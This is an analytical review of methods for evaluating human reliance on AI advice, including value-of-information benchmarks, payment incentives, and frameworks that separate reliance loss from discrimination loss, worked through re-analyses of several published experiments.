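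Suppose each participant in the flight task sees 20 flights, with the AI's prediction as the only signal and scores in dollars. Those who ignore the AI earn $4.00 on average, and those who use it perfectly earn $4.72. Luck affects earnings much more than this, since the standard deviation of a participant's total is about $2.50. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the people using the AI followed only half of its warnings, they would need more than 800 per group.

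Hullman and colleagues treat the comparison between ideal participants as a minimum test for a study. A study too small to distinguish using a signal perfectly from ignoring it completely can't show how well real people use the signal.

Researchers can test changes in the same simulation, such as grading each choice by its expected score, given the probabilities, instead of by how the flight turned out. This removes most of the luck, so about 20 people per group would be enough to tell the two ideal groups apart. A real study would need more because real participants are less consistent.

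In the simulation, a participant who books all 20 flights has about a 9% chance of finishing below zero, so the researchers need to provide a starting balance. About four times in ten, someone who uses the AI perfectly would still earn less than someone who ignores it. Paying by expected score would reduce this unfairness without changing which choices are best, but it would be harder to explain.

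### A well-defined problem in which the forecast is useless

Hullman and colleagues describe an imagined election experiment in which voting is free and changes nothing. It would fail this check at any sample size, because the baseline equals the benchmark and the forecast therefore has no value. The imagined researchers still conclude that an animated forecast led to better decisions, because people who saw it adjusted their voting most to the closeness of the race.

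With the $0.25 charge for voting, the payoffs are:

| | Candidate loses | Candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Do not vote | $0 | $0.50 |
| Vote | −$0.25 | $0.25 |

Clear instructions make the problem well defined, but not voting is better by 25 cents whoever wins, so the forecast is still worth nothing.

Researchers could make the forecast valuable by paying a voter 25 cents if her candidate wins, charging her 25 cents if the candidate loses, and giving non-voters nothing. She should vote whenever the candidate has a better than even chance. If half of the forecasts gave a 70% chance and half gave 30%, they would be worth an average of 5 cents per election to her. However, she would be betting on the winner, whereas someone who votes to influence a result has the most reason to turn out when the race is close. The experiment therefore wouldn't show how forecasts affect turnout, even with clear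 instructions and a useful signal.

### Does money change how people use advice?

Some researchers doubt that paying for performance makes much difference in experiments. Hullman and colleagues reply that payment should make little difference to rational participants when the value of information is small. If a payment has no effect, participants may have had too little to gain, or they may be people who don't respond even to a worthwhile gain. Raising the payment would help only in the first case. The older null result on stakes and trust from Kaur and colleagues' review can't show which case applies, because that experiment tested only a small range of stakes.

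Newer experiments provide good evidence that small payments can change behaviour. In the image-recognition experiment from *When Thinking Pays Off*, participants had five minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £1.80 in all three groups, so the experiment varied what earned money and not how much they could earn. These are the shares of images on which participants accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the image themselves:

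| Type of image | No bonus for solving | Bonus for solving any image | Bonus only when the AI's confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and the AI do equally well | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| The AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

A bonus of a few pence per image sharply reduced how often participants accepted the AI's answer. The paper gives overall acceptance rates of 50.5%, 13.0% and 19.9% for the three groups, but these probably exaggerate the fall. The second group's overall rate is lower than its rate for any of the three types of image, which is impossible for an ordinary average. The researchers gave more weight to participants whose behaviour varied less, so those who almost never accepted the AI's answer counted for more. A simple average across the three types of image gives 48%, 21% and 33%, which is still a large effect.

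Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the bonus for solving any image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. The paper reports that both bonus groups differed significantly from the group without a bonus, but each difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be far from significant with 60 people per group. Researchers who had measured only accuracy might have concluded that participants ignored the money.

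Some participants pursued the bonus in a way the researchers hadn't intended. They chose to solve the image and then entered the AI's answer, which earned the bonus if the answer was right. The rate of matching answers rose from 17.3% without the bonus to 45.4% when it applied to every image. Some of these participants may have looked at the image and agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had chosen to solve images to collect the bonus.

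*Raising the Stakes* is harder to interpret. Its 52 participants diagnosed invented creatures from 40 images, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of them, or 70%. The low-stakes group could earn £1.50 for at least 75% accuracy, or a smaller bonus for at least 60%. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50, but needed 90% accuracy for the full bonus and 75% for any bonus. With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each case than the low-stakes group, was no more accurate, and accepted wrong advice more often. Median trust in the AI was the same in both groups.

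The larger bonus came with a harder target. If the bonus shrank evenly to zero at the lower limit, a participant who followed every recommendation would earn £1.00 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. Someone who saw no way to beat the AI by five percentage points had nothing to gain from the extra £3. The longer decision times suggest that participants responded to the higher stakes, but the bonus, the targets and the description of the disease all differed between the groups, so the cause is unclear. Both groups also rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of 5 out of 5, so the stakes may not have felt very different.

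The extra effort may not have helped. *When Thinking Pays Off* cites a finding by Ho and colleagues that performance pay improves work only on tasks where trying harder makes a difference. If participants can't tell which symptoms they have misread, more time gives them more opportunity to doubt a correct diagnosis. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence that they didn't care about the money.

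### What "I don't know" pays

Another way to test whether people respond to payoffs is to let them decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Without money at stake, people who could consult the AI said "I don't know" far less often than people who couldn't (6% of answers against 36% in the first experiment).

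Three of the experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The others had no money riding on their answers, so they had no financial reason to prefer admitting ignorance to guessing. The shares of "I don't know" answers were:

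| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 (853 people, advice shown automatically) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

When participants in Study 3 had access to the AI and money was at stake, they answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 76% wrongly. Under the stated rule, they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, whereas answering "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing. That loss is large compared with the base payment of £0.30, so participants seem to have ignored an adequate incentive.

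But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and they had no track record to judge it by. In Study 2, people with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right expects to gain 4.7 cents by answering, so answering was the best choice given what these participants believed. At that level of confidence, declining would have been better only if a wrong answer cost more than about 28 cents. The researchers argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was usually wrong, but they are judging the decision by an outcome that participants had no way to foresee.

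Participants did respond to the money in other ways. The drop in requests for advice (from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six questions in Study 3) and the gain in accuracy with the AI (from 7% to 14% in Study 4) are evidence against the claim that small payments have no effect.

The payment had no significant effect on "I don't know" answers in Study 2, where participants read the rule once at the start. In Study 3, a reminder accompanied every question, and the share of such answers rose significantly both with and without the AI. The amounts were the same in both studies, so participants in Study 2 may not have kept the rule in mind. But Study 3 also dropped the confidence ratings, and giving those ratings may have encouraged participants in Study 2 to guess.

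The people without AI in Study 2 are a better example of a weak response to a payoff. With money at stake, their average confidence was 37.7, which suggests that many of their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. Yet they declined to answer only 21% of the time. They may have enjoyed guessing, or assumed that the researchers wouldn't take money back.

A cleaner test would multiply every score by the same factor and leave everything else alone, including the cut-offs, the story and the information about the AI. The best choice on each trial would then stay the same while the value of the advice rose, say from 1 cent to 50 cents per decision. The researchers would also need to remind participants of the payoffs and check that they understood them. If participants used the advice no better at 50 cents, the researchers could rule out a weak incentive as the reason, but they would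 still have to find out whether participants were unwilling to make the effort or unable to benefit from it.

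## Separating too much reliance from reliance on the wrong cases

A participant who has good reason to use an AI's advice can still lose money by following it too often or too rarely, or by following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Telling her how accurate the AI is might correct how often she follows it, but it won't show her which recommendations to reject. Guo and colleagues measure the two losses separately in their 2024 framework.

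### A choice between two answers

They treat the final decision as a choice between the participant's own answer and the AI's. If the answers agree, the choice makes no difference, so only disagreements count. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements on which she submits the AI's answer:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

Here *a* is the participant's final answer, and the two *y*s are the AI's answer and her own. An ideal decision-maker facing the same choice knows how likely each answer is to be right, given the case and both answers, and submits the one with the higher expected score. The appropriate level of reliance is defined as the ideal decision-maker's level, so a participant overrelies if her level is higher than that and underrelies if it is lower.

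The rational baseline in this choice is the score from always submitting the AI's answers or always submitting one's own, whichever is higher. The value of information, Δ, is therefore the most anyone could gain over this baseline by choosing between the two answers case by case.

A reliance level above or below the appropriate one may cost very little. If both answers are worthless, every level from 0% to 100% earns the same score. Guo and colleagues therefore add another reference point, the best score attainable at the participant's own level. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI equally often. She ranks the cases by the AI's advantage over the human and follows it from the top of the list until she has used up her quota. If *R* is the benchmark, *R*ᵐ is this restricted score and *B* is the participant's actual score, the two losses are

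$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by following the AI too much or too little, while discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a participant and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and each correct answer scores one point. On 60 of the questions, the AI has an 80% chance of being right. On the other 40, where it is weak, its chance is only 30%. Whenever the AI is wrong, the participant's own answer is right. The average scores are:

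| | AI followed on the 60 | AI followed on the 40 | Reliance level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.40 |
| Always follows the AI (baseline) | 60 | 40 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Ideal decision-maker (benchmark) | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0.76 |
| Best possible at an 80% level | 60 | 20 | 80% | 0.68 |
| Anna | 45 | 35 | 80% | 0.53 |
| Beth | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0.46 |

The value of information is 0.76 − 0.60, or 0.16. Anna follows the AI on 80% of the disagreements, which is too often. Her reliance loss is (0.76 − 0.68)/0.16 = 0.50, and her discrimination loss is (0.68 − 0.53)/0.16 = 0.94. The losses add up to more than 1 because she scores below the baseline.

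Beth follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so her reliance loss is zero. But half of the recommendations she accepts are in cases where the AI is weak, and her discrimination loss is 1.88. Researchers who compared only reliance levels would find nothing wrong with her decisions, although she scores lower than Anna.

Anna could recover her reliance loss by following the AI less only if she also learned to choose the right cases. If she followed a quarter fewer recommendations of each kind, her reliance level would fall to the appropriate 60%, but her score would also drop, from 0.53 to about 0.50.

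The same problem affects people who always follow the AI. They have a reliance loss of 1.00 and no discrimination loss, because they don't choose which recommendations to accept. Yet some of them may accept every recommendation because they can't tell where the AI is weak. For them, always following the AI is the best policy, and following a random 60% of recommendations would lower their score from 0.60 to 0.52. The "appropriate" level of reliance is therefore right only for people who can tell the cases apart. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

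### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three well-known experiments published in 2019 and 2021. Those experiments used older AI systems, so the results are weak evidence of how much people could add to a current system's answers.

In the 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Half of the reviews were deceptive. Five groups saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with example reviews, a heatmap highlighting words, a random heatmap, or a statement of the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan found that people did better and accepted more predictions when the AI gave them more information. The group that saw the AI's accuracy did best.

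In the re-analysis, the AI alone outscored every group. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the human answers, so participants would have done well to accept every prediction. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Both losses are also divided by the value of information, so a small value inflates them. If that value were 0.02, a shortfall of five percentage points would count as a loss of 2.5.

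The heatmap and accuracy groups had similar reliance losses, but the accuracy group had a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped participants recognise where the AI was better than they were. The figure was the same for every review, so participants couldn't identify the AI's mistakes from it alone. They may have used it to judge how sure they needed to be of their own answer before overriding the AI.

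In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw an explanation of its top answer, explanations of its top two, or a mixture that varied by question. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance, because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

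Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more often than was appropriate, but this accounted for only a small part of the lost score. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Participants had beaten the baseline but were still far below the benchmark. General warnings about the AI would therefore recover little of the lost score, and Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise when it is likely to fail. The type of question may partly explain why overreliance lowered the score so little. With four options, the participant and the AI can choose different wrong answers, and switching from one to the other does not change the score.

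The third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021), asked participants to read defendants' profiles and predict re-arrest, both as a probability and as a yes-or-no answer. One group saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other answered first, then saw the assessment and could revise. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the re-analysis, the group that answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This finding is less secure than the others. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with a different estimate of the benchmark and report that the results agree, but they write there that the other group had the lower reliance loss.

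Calculating the reliance level requires participants' own answers, but the group that saw the AI's assessment from the start never gave any. Guo and colleagues therefore model each missing answer as a draw from the answers people gave to the same case. As a result, a participant who would have agreed with the AI anyway may appear to have followed it.

They also conclude that people were better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers, because the probabilities scored higher under the Brier rule. Much of that advantage comes from the rule. Suppose a participant correctly believes that re-arrest has a 60% chance. Answering "yes" scores 0.60 on average, while reporting 60% scores 0.76, although both answers express the same belief. In general, when the likelier outcome has probability *p*, reporting *p* scores (1 − *p*)² more on average than naming that outcome.

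A comparison within each task avoids this problem. With the AI's help, participants gave better probabilities than people working alone, but their yes-or-no answers were no better. This fits Fogliato and colleagues' observation that no single cut-off linked participants' probabilities to their choices. The result could also mean that many participants' estimates improved without crossing their own cut-offs.

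### Estimating the benchmark when every case is different

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how often each answer is right for a given signal. That is simple if the same signal comes up many times with different outcomes. But every hotel review has its own text and a single correct label, so the data can't directly show how often reviews like it are deceptive. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower bound.

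For the upper bound, they treat the experimental data as the complete data-generating model. An ideal decision-maker who recognises a unique review then knows its label, and she picks the right answer whenever either the participant or the AI has given it. In the example of 100 disagreements, she would score 1.00 instead of 0.76, and the value of information would rise from 0.16 to 0.40. A participant who made the best possible choice on every case and scored 0.76 would then get a discrimination loss of 0.60, even though she lost points only to chance.

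The upper bound therefore brings back the hindsight of outcome-graded reliance, which the framework was meant to replace.

Guo and colleagues estimate the lower bound by sorting similar signals into clusters and finding the better answer for each cluster as a whole. Merging signals discards information, so it can't raise the ideal score. If the clusters are too small, the estimate starts to fit noise in the data, so they check it on held-out cases. Clusters can also be too large. If one cluster contained all 100 disagreements, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and neither loss could be calculated because the formulas would divide by zero.

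The main results use the upper bound. Guo and colleagues report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. This matters most for the LSAT experiment, where part of the large discrimination loss under the upper bound must be bad luck. Discrimination loss was still the main source of loss in that experiment under the lower bound.

One detail of the method could make the loss from overreliance look smaller than it was. Suppose a participant and the AI disagree on ten of 20 trials, the AI's answer is better on six of the ten, and the participant follows it on eight. Even the best choice of eight disagreements includes two bad recommendations, so the participant should have some reliance loss. But the paper describes ranking all 20 trials, including those on which the two answers agree. Accepting the AI's answer on those trials loses nothing, so they rank above the bad recommendations.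 The imagined decision-maker can accept the AI's answer on two of them instead of following two bad recommendations, which makes the reliance loss zero. If the calculation followed this description, it could partly explain why the loss from overreliance was so small in the LSAT experiment. Ranking only the disagreements, as the definition of the reliance level implies, would avoid the problem.

### Four places where a decision can go wrong

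A discrimination loss doesn't reveal why someone followed the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues mention two possible reasons, which are misjudging the AI's chance of being right and misjudging one's own. Hullman and colleagues divide the loss more finely, by the stage at which the decision went wrong:

- *Prior loss* comes from starting with different beliefs from those the researchers assume.
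- *Receiver loss* comes from failing to extract the information in the signal, for example by misreading a chart.
- *Updating loss* comes from combining the signal and the prior incorrectly.
- *Optimization loss*, mentioned earlier, comes from failing to pick the best action for one's beliefs.

In the earlier example of 100 flights, a warning from the AI raised the chance of a delay from 20% to 40%. Under the flight payoffs, the best choice was then to refuse. Four participants could all book the flight for different reasons:

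| Source of loss | What happened | Her estimate of the chance of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | She thought only 10% of flights ran late | 23% |
| Receiver | She misread the warning as "no delay" | 11% |
| Updating | She moved only halfway from 20% to 40% | 30% |
| Optimization | She chose the likelier outcome and ignored the payoffs | 40% |

The four participants each lose 0.12 on average, but they need different help. Stating the base rate would help the participant with the wrong prior, and a clearer display would help the one who misread the warning. Displaying the 40% directly would help the one who gave the warning too little weight. The last participant already has the right probability and needs a reminder of the payoffs. Misunderstanding the task can also cause a loss at any of these stages.

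Besides asking participants for their beliefs, researchers can use a method from Wu and colleagues' work on charts, which measures how well an ideal decision-maker could do if she saw only the participants' answers. Suppose a participant books after every warning and refuses after every prediction of no delay. She scores poorly, but an ideal decision-maker could tell from her choices exactly what the AI predicted, reverse them, and reach the benchmark. The participant received the information but used it badly. If even the ideal decision-maker couldn't do well from the answers, then the answers don't contain the information. Hullman and colleagues consider it an open problem how to estimate each loss without bias.

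### Bad judgment or missing information

The ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework knows the full data-generating model, including how often the AI and people are each right on each kind of case. Participants in the three experiments didn't have this information. One of Lai and Tan's groups learned the AI's accuracy, but that single figure is only a small part of the full model.

This conflicts with the standard that Hullman and colleagues set out, under which the normative decision depends on what participants were told. Jessica Hullman and Jason Hartline co-wrote both papers, and the later one recommends the earlier framework as a way to account for what participants already know. The conflict remains, because participants still don't know when the AI's answer is better than their own.

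Missing information can account for most of a measured loss. Suppose Anna knows that the AI is right on 60% of the disagreements but can't tell in which of them it is more likely to be right. Her best policy is to follow it every time, which scores 0.60. She actually scores 0.53, which is 0.23 below the benchmark. Missing information accounts for 0.16 of that gap, and her own choices account for the other 0.07. In the framework's units, missing information is 1.00 of her total loss of 1.44.

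The full benchmark is still useful to someone designing a display, because it shows how much better people could do with the right information, including information that participants lacked and a better display might supply. Guo and colleagues mostly draw conclusions about design. For instance, they suggest that explanations should convey how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth, as well as how the AI arrived at them. The large discrimination loss in the LSAT experiment supports that suggestion, but it doesn't establish that participants reasoned badly with the information they had.

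In this analysis, an explanation doesn't help the ideal decision-maker, because she already knows what each combination of case and recommendation implies about the answer. A real participant doesn't know this, so an explanation may give her new information. If explanations reduce the discrimination loss, they may have supplied missing facts, improved people's reasoning, or both.

Researchers could separate these effects by calculating a second benchmark using only the information participants received. The gap between the two benchmarks would measure the loss due to missing information, and only the rest of the loss could be the participants' fault. Researchers could also test whether missing information explains the discrimination loss by giving the missing facts to a randomly chosen group. In the example, they could label each of the 100 cases as one where the AI is strong or weak and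 state its accuracy for each label. If the discrimination loss disappeared in that group, lack of information had probably caused it.

### Answers between the human's and the AI's

Reliance cannot be treated as a choice between the participant's own answer and the AI's when participants can give any number. Suppose the true chance of re-arrest is 60%, a participant's first estimate is 40%, and the AI's is 80%. Submitting either estimate scores 0.72 on average under the Brier rule, but submitting their average, 60%, scores 0.76. The participant can therefore beat a benchmark that allows only the two original answers. Her reliance level is also unclear, because she has neither kept her answer nor adopted the AI's. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it applies to the re-arrest probabilities they re-analysed.

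A smaller version of the problem arises with multiple-choice questions. A participant who sees that the AI disagrees with her may think again and choose an option that neither of them had picked. If that option is right, she has done better than an ideal decision-maker who could choose only between her first answer and the AI's.

### Measuring information that people leave unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, avoid this difficulty by asking a different question. They measure how much a piece of information could add to the decisions people have already made. They treat those decisions as a signal, on the reasoning that any information people used must show up in their answers. Let *R*(*D*) be the best expected score for an ideal decision-maker who sees only the decisions *D*, and *R*(*D*, *V*) her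 best score when she also sees the information *V*. The *agent-complementary information value* is the difference:

$$\text{ACIV}(V; D) = R(D, V) - R(D)$$

The decisions can be numbers or free text, and nobody has to classify them as following or rejecting the AI. A high value means that people have not used some useful information, while a low value means either that the information is worth little or that they have already used it.

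In the example of 100 disagreements, *V* is the label that marks the AI as strong or weak on each case. Anna rejects the AI's answer on 20 cases, but the AI is right on 13.5 of them on average, so someone who saw only her decisions should still follow the AI every time and score 0.60. Seeing the label too would raise the score to 0.76. The label adds the full 0.16 because Anna's decisions contain none of its useful information. If another participant follows the AI on 50 of its strong cases and 10 of its weak ones, someone who saw only her decisions could score 0.66, and the label would add 0.10.

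To estimate these scores from data, researchers train one model to predict the state from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the extra information. They choose the best action under each prediction and compare the scores. The models can overfit, as the earlier benchmarks can, so Guo and colleagues recommend testing them on separate data and checking that their probabilities are calibrated.

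Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2022 experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. People's first answers contained about 15% of the value of all the information in the analysis, and the AI's predictions contained about 65%. People's revised answers contained only about 30%. People who copied the AI would have given answers containing all of its information, so many participants must have discounted or ignored it. Guo and colleagues instead suggest that participants simply relied on the AI without processing what its predictions conveyed.

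The method can also identify which features of a video people overlook. Knowing whether a face flickered could have improved the human answers more than the AI's predictions, so people could have done better by paying more attention to flicker. However, the percentages depend on which information researchers include. The analysis used seven features labelled by hand, so it would miss any other useful clue in the videos unless that clue influenced a person's answer or the AI's.

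A high value shows that people could benefit from an AI, but they may not do so in practice. Guo and colleagues compared the two using existing data from 1,088 people, who gave answers with confidence ratings before and after seeing an AI's. The table gives the value of the AI's ratings and the actual improvement, both in terms of squared error:

| Task | Value of the AI's information | Actual improvement | Share realised |
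|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

They conclude that the value predicts the improvement. The match is loose, since people improved more than twice as much on the cities task as on the census task, even though the AI could help less on the cities task. With only four tasks, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

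They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One of them used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them, and its predictions therefore had more to add to the human estimates. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a standard explanation of how much each feature had moved it, and a third group saw this explanation with highlights on the features that supplied information missing from people's earlier estimates. The average error fell by these percentage points:

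| | No explanation | Standard explanation | Explanation with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with more to add | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with less to add | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the AI with more to add helped people more only when highlights showed them where its extra information was. The paper reports that this AI led to greater improvement, but the overall difference was only 0.28 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.555), and the AI did slightly worse in two of the three columns. The difference in the column with highlights was significant, but the test treated each person's 12 estimates as independent, which probably exaggerates the certainty.

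The payment may have contributed to the weak overall result. Participants earned a bonus of $3 minus their average squared error divided by three billion. The average covered all 24 estimates, only half of which they made with the AI. Using the better model's extra information ideally would have raised the bonus by about 11 cents, compared with 6 cents for the other model, so participants who missed the difference between the two models lost only about 5 cents.
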